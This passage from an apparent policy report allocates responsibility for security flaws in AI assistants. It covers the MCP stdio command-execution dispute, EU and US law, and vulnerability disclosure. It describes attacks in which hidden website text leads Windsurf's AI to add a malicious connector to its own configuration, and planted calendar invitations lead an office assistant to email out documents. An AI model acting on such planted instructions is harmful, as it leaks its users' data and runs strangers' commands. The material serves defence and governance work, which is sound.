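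### Duties that fall between the parties

Testing the whole system with a customer firm's own data and permissions is the duty most likely to be missed. Only that firm can do it, but it may assume that the supplier already has. After an update, too, each company may test only its own part and leave the combination untested.

Warnings can also fail to reach the firm using the assistant. The connector's maker may find a flaw but not know who uses its code, particularly if customers download it from a public repository. If the software company has closed or has abandoned the assistant, it won't pass on a warning or install a repair. If an employee adopted the assistant without the firm's knowledge, nobody at the firm is expecting a warning.

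The flaw that sends minutes to the wrong client is harder to assign to anyone, because it involves no attacker and the published schemes deal with security. The software company could call it a user's mistake, the firm could blame the software company, and both could blame the model. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment and warn that people who suffer harm may be passed from one support desk to another.

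One practical remedy is to give the company that sold the finished product every duty that the contract doesn't assign to someone else. That company has a contract with the firm using the product and chooses its own suppliers, so it is in the best position to find out which part failed. It could then try to recover the cost from the supplier responsible. The law may divide the duties differently, whatever the contract says.

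### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In April 2026, Anthropic and the security firm OX Security disagreed about who should act on a risk in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connectors. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and, according to the MCP blog, donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. OX still described MCP as Anthropic's creation and responsibility, and asked Anthropic to change it.

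An MCP connector can run on a remote machine or on the same machine as the application. For a local connector, the application usually uses stdio (standard input/output). It runs a command to start the connector as a separate program, such as one that runs a particular Python file, and then exchanges text with it. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers build with, run whatever command the configuration contains.

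Letting the SDK run a command to start a connector is safe if the application's developer wrote the command. But a stranger who can change the command can run programs on the machine with the application's permissions. The SDK checks whether the command has started a connector only after running it, so a command that does something else still runs before the application reports an error.

#### What OX found

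OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design decision in MCP rather than a coding mistake. OX's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. They also submitted a harmless test connector to 11 online directories, and nine accepted it.

OX Security's report describes how strangers could reach the command in different ways depending on the product. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, let people configure connectors without logging in, and the researchers found more than 915 copies of it on the open internet. Letta, a platform for agents, offered only remote connectors on its settings page, but its servers also accepted local ones if someone altered the request. In the programming tool Windsurf, hidden text from a website could make the AI add a connector to its own configuration file, and Windsurf then ran the new command without asking.

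OX called the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although the victim first had to copy a prompt from the attacker's website. OX also found the programming tools Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but those attacks needed some action from the user.

The scale is less certain than the headlines suggested. OX, which sells tools that detect the problem, reported more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. One machine can account for many downloads, and a server is in danger only if an outsider can influence the command. bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* changed OX's upper estimate of 200,000 instances to more than 200,000 potentially exposed public servers. Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* considered OX's report worth reading but said the technical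 finding was narrower than its headline.

#### The proposed fixes

OX suggested two main changes to the SDKs. Developers could list the permitted commands in advance, so that users could choose only from that list. Alternatively, a developer who wanted to allow any command would have to set a flag whose name made the danger obvious. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that MCP could block arbitrary commands unless developers set such a flag.

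A list of permitted commands has to be strict to work. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got past this by changing the options that followed a permitted command. A safer list would specify the entire command, including its options. The flag would make the developer aware of the danger and give security scanners something to search for, but it wouldn't protect a product whose developer had switched it on and still let strangers supply commands.

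OX Security overstated the benefit when it claimed that a single change of this kind would "instantly" protect every downstream project. Each project would first have to install the new SDK, and those that let users add their own local connectors would have to redesign that feature or switch on the dangerous mode. These drawbacks nearly reversed the result in the invented example.

#### What Anthropic said

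Anthropic declined to change the protocol, and OX quotes only one word of its explanation, "expected". OX also reports, without quotation marks, that Anthropic considers stdio's behaviour a secure default and sanitisation (removing or rejecting dangerous input) the developer's responsibility. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes the "secure default" description to OX and says "expected" is the only word Anthropic explicitly stated on the record. Anthropic had made no separate public statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment. It also didn't object when OX said it would publish.

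According to bdtechtalks, Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, also said that the behaviour was by design. LangChain held that application authors must validate their inputs, and makers of programming tools argued that users must decide which workspaces to trust. Their shared reason was that a universal standard is more useful if it doesn't limit which programs developers can start.

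According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's best technical argument is that sanitising the command would either break stdio or move the malicious instruction one layer down. For example, an SDK might allow a command that runs a Python file, and the malicious instruction could be in that file. This is a good argument against expecting a filter to solve the problem, but a much weaker one against the flag, which leaves stdio working and only makes developers choose the risk deliberately.

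#### The project's own rules

The maintainers' published rules give a fuller explanation than Anthropic's one word. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious connector "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that stdio is not a sandbox, so deployments that run connectors with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. But this passage concerns attacks between an application and a connector, whereas in several of OX's cases an outsider chose which program the application would start.

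Separate security guidance from the Model Context Protocol project does describe that attack, including a malicious start-up command in an application's configuration. It requires applications that offer one-click installation of local connectors to show the user the full command, warn that it runs code, and wait for approval. It also recommends that they run the connector in a sandbox. The project's proposal for such rules, *MCP client security requirements for local server*, notes that VS Code and Cursor already had approval windows, but that other developers might leave them out unless the specification required them.

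An approval window can help someone installing a connector on their own computer, but it may not help much, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused a dangerous command. It can't protect an open LangFlow server, because the person giving approval may be the attacker.

#### Who should have acted

The application developers made the most direct mistake, because they let outsiders supply commands. The CVE rule on shared functionality supports assigning the vulnerability to them, because developers can use MCP securely by writing the command into the application. OX obtained its CVEs for individual products. But deciding which product has the vulnerability doesn't show who could prevent the next one with the least effort.

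The record of downstream repairs supports making a change upstream. OX Security's list of ten affected products marks three as patched, six as reported and one as having a warning. OX says it notified LangFlow's maintainers on January 11 and received a direct acknowledgement on March 18, 66 days later. More products may have been patched since the list was made, but new developers can still repeat the mistake because the SDK doesn't alert them to it by default.

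The maintainers have the better argument about sanitising commands, but OX is more persuasive about the default. Adding a flag would take the maintainers little work compared with thousands of separate checks, and developers who need arbitrary commands could still use them. Application developers would remain responsible for preventing strangers from accessing the setting.

#### Later changes to MCP

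The project published a major new version of the specification on July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and of the opening exchange between application and connector, along with stricter rules for authorisation. None of the listed changes restricts the commands an application may run. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) still has the application start a local connector as a separate program, and does not require a list of approved commands. SecurityWeek reported that Akamai, an internet infrastructure company that studied the new version, said it removed several classes of vulnerability but made security in some new areas depend heavily on the quality of the implementation.

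The maintainers accepted breaking changes for other purposes in the July release, which weakens the possible objection that a safer default would break existing products. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement warned developers that moving to the new SDKs would take some work. The project also adopted a policy of giving at least 12 months' notice before it removes a feature, and it could use the same process to phase out unrestricted commands as the default.

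The next version of the specification is due on March 30, 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Under the normal schedule, proposals must be final two and a half months earlier, in mid-January. The SDKs' maintainers might not have to wait for the new version, because adding a flag might only require changing the libraries.

### Assigning the office assistant's tasks

If the assistant starts its calendar connector through stdio, the software company should write the full command into the harness and give customers no setting that changes it. The company shouldn't wait for the MCP maintainers, because it can make this change immediately and would need to control the setting even if the SDK had a flag.

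The software company has the most tasks in the table because it controls the harness and deals with both the suppliers and the firm. The last column gives a fallback for each task in case the responsible party refuses to act or no longer exists.

| Task | Who must act | Why | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model more resistant to planted text | Model developer | Only it can retrain the model | The software company changes model or limits the assistant further |
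| Pass on the sender's address with each invitation | Connector's maker | It decides which calendar data the connector supplies | The software company replaces the connector |
| Block searches and emails that the employee's request didn't call for | Software company | One change to the harness protects every customer | The firm turns off outside mail |
| Keep strangers from changing the connector's start-up command | Software company | It configures the connector | It stops using local connectors |
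| Repair a flaw in the agent framework | Framework's maintainers | One repair can serve every product that uses it | The software company pays for a repair or changes framework |
| Give notice of a new model version | Model developer | It knows the release date first | The software company stays on a fixed version if it can |
| Test all the parts together after a change | Software company | It chose the parts and can run them together | The firm delays the update or suspends the assistant |
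| Choose which folders the assistant can open | The firm | It knows what the folders contain | The software company leaves them disconnected by default |
| Test the assistant with the firm's real permissions | The firm, using tests from the software company | Nobody else has the same accounts and folders | The firm's manager refuses to accept the remaining risk |
| Show full addresses when contacts have similar names | Software company | It controls the approval screen | The firm requires staff to check addresses before sending |
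| Check that a message is going to the intended person | Employee | Only the employee knows whom they meant | The harness holds the message |
| Stop outgoing mail during a leak | Whichever of the firm and the software company learns first | Speed matters more than fault | The other one stops it |
| Pay for an urgent repair to the assistant | Software company | It sold the product and can seek the cost from a supplier at fault | The firm relies on its contract or the law |

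## What the law requires of each party

A company isn't obliged to do a task just because there is a good reason to give it that task. Some of the tasks in the office assistant example are legal duties, which apply whatever the companies have agreed among themselves, while others bind a company only if it accepted them in a contract. Suppose the firm with 500 staff is in the European Union and the software company sells the assistant there. Several EU laws could then apply to the same leak, each with its own roles, deadlines and starting date.

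### Roles and dates in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on providers, who develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority. The software company is therefore the provider of the office assistant, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the firm is a deployer. The connector's maker is a third-party supplier.

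*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the parties more finely into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that AI supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles, so even this finer division may not be enough. For example, if an employee adopts an assistant without telling the firm, the firm may not count as a deployer, because it never authorised the use.

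The Act's security rules for AI systems cover only those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Ordinary office work is in neither annex, so these rules do not require the software company to stop planted invitations, even if documents leak.

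The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

The rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could discourage repairs. The maker of an older recruitment tool might hesitate to rebuild its harness so that the model plans before it reads, because an authority could treat the rebuild as a significant change and require the whole system to comply. Adding another filter would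 carry less legal risk but would protect less well.

### Security of high-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

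- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model

An instruction planted in a job application would fit both the general rule and the third item in Article 15, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. Article 15 also covers flaws that need no attacker, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise when the systems interact with people.

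Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider whose tests put the rate at no more than 1% per attempt couldn't tell from the text whether that level of resistance was appropriate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, but they don't have to declare how often attacks succeed. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the related rules for the largest models. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks.

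Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose the firm's personnel department starts using the office assistant to rank job applications. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The firm would then have to meet Article 15, even though it can't change the model or the harness. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

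It is unclear how much a customer has to do to change a system's purpose. A written policy of ranking every applicant with the assistant would probably be enough. The answer is less clear if one manager asks it to compare two CVs, and the firm might not know that this happened.

The software company would no longer be the provider of that particular system but would have to help the firm comply. It would need to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the firm access for testing. The six leaks in 200 attempts would clearly be relevant. But the software company owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The firm could then have a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs, so it should check the software company's terms for such a restriction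 before the personnel department begins.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The provider would need agreements with the model developer and the connector's maker, but not with the agent framework's volunteers, because the rule exempts free and open-source components. The exemption does not cover free and open-source general-purpose models.

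The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. They could help a small company negotiate with a large model developer, but the developer could still refuse them. The Omnibus strengthened the underlying duties by allowing large fines for failing to cooperate or to make such agreements.

### What model developers must tell their customers

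The model developer's duties apply whether or not anyone uses its model in a high-risk system. Since 2 August 2025, the European Commission's *Article 53* has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what those models can and can't do. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

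Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum content of the documentation, including the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, and information about its training data. It doesn't require attack success rates. The software company could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations well without knowing how often planted text takes control of it. The model developer could point to that omission and to Article 53's protection of confidential business information. The software company has the better reading of Article 53's purpose, but a developer that supplied everything in Annex XII and a general warning about prompt injection would have a reasonable defence.

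Most developers of open-source models are exempt from the duty to supply this documentation. The exemption covers models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they present systemic risk.

The rules that apply to a model depend partly on the amount of computation used to train it. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review. The small document-search model that the software company runs itself probably falls below both thresholds. Adapting that model or fine-tuning a larger one wouldn't automatically make the company a provider of a general-purpose model, according to the Commission's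 *General FAQ*.

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four further duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

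These duties may do little to protect the office assistant. The adversarial testing is meant to find systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety, and the duty to protect the model mainly concerns threats such as the theft of its weights. A developer could fulfil both duties while strangers still stole documents through its customers' products. An attack that worked against thousands of products built on the same model would more plausibly count as a systemic risk.

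Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the voluntary code of practice, this means within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

### Serious incidents in high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report any serious incident to the authorities in the country where the incident happened. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats this definition.

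Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and always within 15 days. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the assistant leaked applicants' files while the firm was using it for recruitment, the firm might have to report the leak as a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

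The best reading is that this duty, set out in Article 73, has formally applied since August 2026 but covers no systems until December 2027. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73 itself, but it did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk. It also left existing systems outside the Act's high-risk regime unless their design later changes significantly.

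A provider will send its report to the AI Office or a national authority, depending on who made the model. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that come from the same company or group as their underlying model. If a high-risk Google product built on Gemini had a serious incident, Google would therefore normally report it to the AI Office. The office assistant's maker rents its model from another company, so a national authority would supervise the assistant. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

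### Exploited vulnerabilities in digital products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices whether or not they contain AI. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep an inventory of components, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting the product's security must report it through a single platform to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

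| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

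A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Neither the software company's own tests nor a report from a friendly researcher would meet this condition. If a log shows that a stranger's invitation made the assistant send out a real document, the company has 24 hours to give its early warning, even if it doesn't know how many customers the attacker reached or have a fix ready.

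An AI service delivered only online may fall outside the Act. If employees use the office assistant only through a web browser, the software company supplies a service, not a product with digital elements. If the company also supplies a desktop program, phone app or browser extension, that software is a product. The company's servers count as part of the product if it couldn't perform one of its functions without them. The same server flaw could therefore be reportable for one assistant but not for another, depending on whether customers install anything.

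The model developer's API probably isn't part of the software company's product, because the software company didn't design it and isn't responsible for its development. The connector's maker has its own reporting duty if it supplies installed code commercially, but volunteers who publish the agent framework without any commercial activity have no such duty.

A service that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover may still come under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services. NIS2 covers many cloud providers of medium size or larger. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report a month later. The directive usually doesn't require them to report a serious flaw that nobody has exploited, because the duty applies to significant incidents.

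### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the law most likely to cover the office assistant's leak. The firm is the controller of the personal data in its mail and documents, because it decides how and why to use that data. The software company is a processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf. Both must keep the data reasonably secure.

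If personal data leaks, the software company must tell the firm without undue delay. The firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the firm must tell them too.

The GDPR's rules apply even if nobody attacked the system. If the assistant sends confidential minutes to a client whose name resembles a colleague's, and the minutes contain personal data, the firm may have to report a breach. The GDPR is therefore the only EU law discussed here that already covers both of the assistant's flaws. It doesn't protect a secret formula or a price list that contains no personal data, so the firm has to rely on other laws and its contract for those.

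### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software as a product even when customers use it only online, so a service outside the Cyber Resilience Act can still lead to liability.

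A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A court considers safety-related cybersecurity requirements, foreseeable interaction with other products, and any ability the product has to learn after release. Under older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product. The Directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe, as long as this was within the manufacturer's control.

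A manufacturer could have some defence if it offered a fix and the owner didn't install it. This would rarely help the maker of an online assistant, because the maker installs updates itself. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the flaw.

Prompt injection will make the test of expected safety difficult to apply. A manufacturer could argue that people aren't entitled to expect complete resistance to an attack that nobody knows how to prevent. An injured person could answer that the harness should have blocked the harmful action even when the attack on the model succeeded. The injured person's argument is stronger if such a design was practical, because the claim concerns the whole product and not just the model. The manufacturer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, since researchers have described it publicly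 for years.

Even so, the firm couldn't use the Directive to recover the losses the office assistant caused. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Damage to property or data used for professional purposes doesn't count, and neither does a loss of privacy by itself. The patient in Sheh and Geappen's example would have a much better claim. If an invented test result led to the wrong treatment and the treatment caused an injury, the patient could seek compensation from the summariser's manufacturer.

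A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The disclosed evidence could include the record in which an executive accepted the remaining risk. An entry showing that the company had rejected a stronger safeguard might help the injured person's case, but omitting it would leave the next executive with less information about the danger.

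### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal statute equivalent to the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act. Some states have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, but those laws mainly concern catastrophic harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

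SB 53 defines such incidents narrowly. They include unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of a firm's documents through a planted invitation would fall far below these thresholds. The software company has no duties under the law because it doesn't train a frontier model.

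New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. A developer that sells nationwide has to check each state's definitions. These laws are unlikely to help a deployer with an ordinary data leak.

Federal measures on AI safety are largely voluntary. NIST publishes a framework for managing AI risks, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the order couldn't repeal those laws by itself.

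Older federal law gives regulators more power over ordinary AI products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about security. In 2025 it ordered GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, to set up a comprehensive security programme after alleging that it had misled customers about its protection. The software company could face similar action if it advertised the assistant as immune to prompt injection while its own tests showed leaks. Every state also requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak.

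### What contracts usually disclaim

If no statute gives the firm a claim, how much it can recover depends on its contract. Standard terms for business software commonly provide the service "as is", give no warranty that AI output is accurate, and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. They also tend to make the customer responsible for checking output and choosing permissions. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, so the firm and the software company could expect no compensation from the framework's volunteers.

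Many business contracts limit the supplier's total liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the firm pays €30 per month for each of its 500 employees, the cap is €180,000. A leak that cost €2 million would leave the firm with at least €1.82 million in losses.

A similar cap in the software company's contract with the model developer can leave the software company exposed to a flaw shared by all its customers, even if each contract's cap looks reasonable alone. Suppose the software company pays the developer €600,000 a year, and the same attack works on 20 customers the size of the firm. The software company could owe those customers up to €3.6 million but recover no more than €600,000 from the developer, assuming the developer was liable at all.

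The firm should try to negotiate a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality and personal data. It could also require prompt notice of vulnerabilities, access to test results, and a right to end the contract if the software company doesn't fix a serious flaw. A small customer may have to accept the standard terms, in which case disconnecting sensitive folders will protect it more than the contract does.

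Contracts can't remove every liability. The Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person. The firm can't pass its GDPR duties to the software company by contract, although it may be able to recover some of the cost.

### China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities

China requires companies to tell the government about vulnerabilities much earlier than the EU does. Its Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. A supplier of software or hardware must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The supplier must also repair the flaw promptly and tell affected users how to protect themselves.

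The rules also restrict researchers, who generally can't publish a vulnerability before a fix is available or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. If the office assistant's maker sold a product covered by these rules, finding a vulnerability in its own tests could be enough to start the two-day reporting period. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it wouldn't have to report the vulnerability until it had evidence of a real attack.

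Early reporting could help a government warn the operators of hospitals or power stations. It also creates a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could use, and security researchers outside China worry that the Chinese state could use them for espionage. The EU requires reports on fewer flaws, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because an early warning may arrive well before a fix.

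In December 2021 a Chinese ministry penalised Alibaba Cloud by suspending a partnership with it for six months, because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging tool. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the tool's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure normally recommends.

### What authorities can enforce

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties begin well before authorities can fine anyone for breaching them, because the article that sets the Act's fines doesn't apply until December 2027.

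| Law | When the duties apply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | Since 2 August 2025, with extra time for older models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 15 and 25) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, serious incidents (Article 73) | Formally since 2 August 2026, but in practice with the high-risk rules | Set by national law, or up to €15 million or 3% from the AI Office |
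| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, from 11 December 2027 |
| GDPR, security and breach reporting | Since 25 May 2018 | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation to the injured person |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
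| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The maximum for most of the EU fines is the higher of the two amounts. The AI Act uses the lower amount for small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies.

Data protection law has the longest record of enforcement. In December 2024, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €251 million over a flaw in Facebook's code that had exposed about 29 million accounts in 2018. Most of the fine was for failing to build data protection into the design, and €11 million was for failing to report and document the breach properly. The case didn't involve a language model, but the office assistant's maker could face similar questions about its design and records.

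The AI Act has much less of an enforcement record. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and authorities can't yet enforce Article 15.

### The office assistant's legal duties

The table applies if the firm uses the assistant for ordinary office work and the software company supplies a desktop app as well as the online service.

| Party | Duties by the end of 2026 | What could add to them |
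|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Give the software company documentation on the model; if the model has systemic risk, test it, secure it and report serious incidents | A written agreement with the provider, if someone turns the assistant into a high-risk system |
| Connector's maker | Report exploited vulnerabilities in its installed code | Full Cyber Resilience Act duties from December 2027 |
| Framework's volunteers | Probably none, if they have no commercial activity | Selling the framework or paid versions of it |
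| Software company | Keep personal data secure; tell the firm about personal data breaches; report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours | Security updates and an inventory from December 2027; liability for injuries caused by versions released after 9 December 2026 |
| The firm | Keep personal data secure; report personal data breaches within 72 hours unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk | A provider's duties, once the high-risk rules apply, if it uses the assistant to rank job applicants |
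| Employee | No separate duty under these product laws | The firm's own policies and the employment contract |

If the software company dropped the desktop app, it would probably lose its reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, though NIS2 might impose a similar one. Its duties to the firm under the GDPR would stay the same.

None of these laws clearly requires the software company to tell its customers about the six leaks in its own tests if no attacker has yet used the flaw. The GDPR requires a processor to give its customer the information needed to show that the data are secure, and the firm could argue that this includes the test results. A contract that requires notice of serious vulnerabilities within a fixed number of days would be more reliable than that argument.

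## Taking in reports and warning others who are affected

The software company found the office assistant's leak in its own tests, but someone outside the company could have found it first. Suppose a security researcher subscribes to the assistant, sends it planted invitations from a second account and sees it email out a document. The software company, its customers and perhaps the makers of similar products need to know. Whether they find out depends on how easily she can report the flaw and what the company does with her report.

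### A report from start to finish

The researcher first needs to know where to send her report. A company can publish this information in security.txt, a short text file on its website. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* describes the disclose.io project's tools for writing such a file and its lookup service for finding a company's reporting channel. Without a proper channel, her report may end up in a customer support queue.

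She then needs to know the scope, meaning which products she may test and which findings the company wants. The software company could let her attack the assistant through email, invitations and files, as long as she uses her own accounts and invented documents. It should also tell ordinary users where to report mistakes such as minutes sent to the wrong client, since they will probably notice these before researchers do.

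Testing someone else's system can break its terms of service or laws on computer misuse. To reassure researchers, a company can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends safe harbours because terms that forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection can deter researchers.

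The software company can make promises only for itself, so the researcher might still breach the model developer's usage policy. New laws may not help her either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten American state bills on frontier AI, although the bills regulate developers, not researchers.

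When a report arrives, a member of staff should tell the researcher when she will hear more and who is handling her report. The company then reproduces the flaw, repairs it, invites her to attack the repaired version, warns the other organisations affected and publishes an account. It should agree a publication date with her early, because a researcher who hears nothing for months may publish alone.

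For flaws it finds in other people's software, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out. This timetable doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### Which reports companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no public channel for reports at 96 of them, or 36%. They searched security.txt files, reporting platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites. Another 40% of vendors paid for valid reports through a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% published only a contact.

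Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Those policies were also more complete in other ways, with 67% containing a safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't mention AI. This is probably because companies with well-developed programmes were more likely to have considered AI, in which case adding a paragraph on AI wouldn't improve a weak programme.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

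| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

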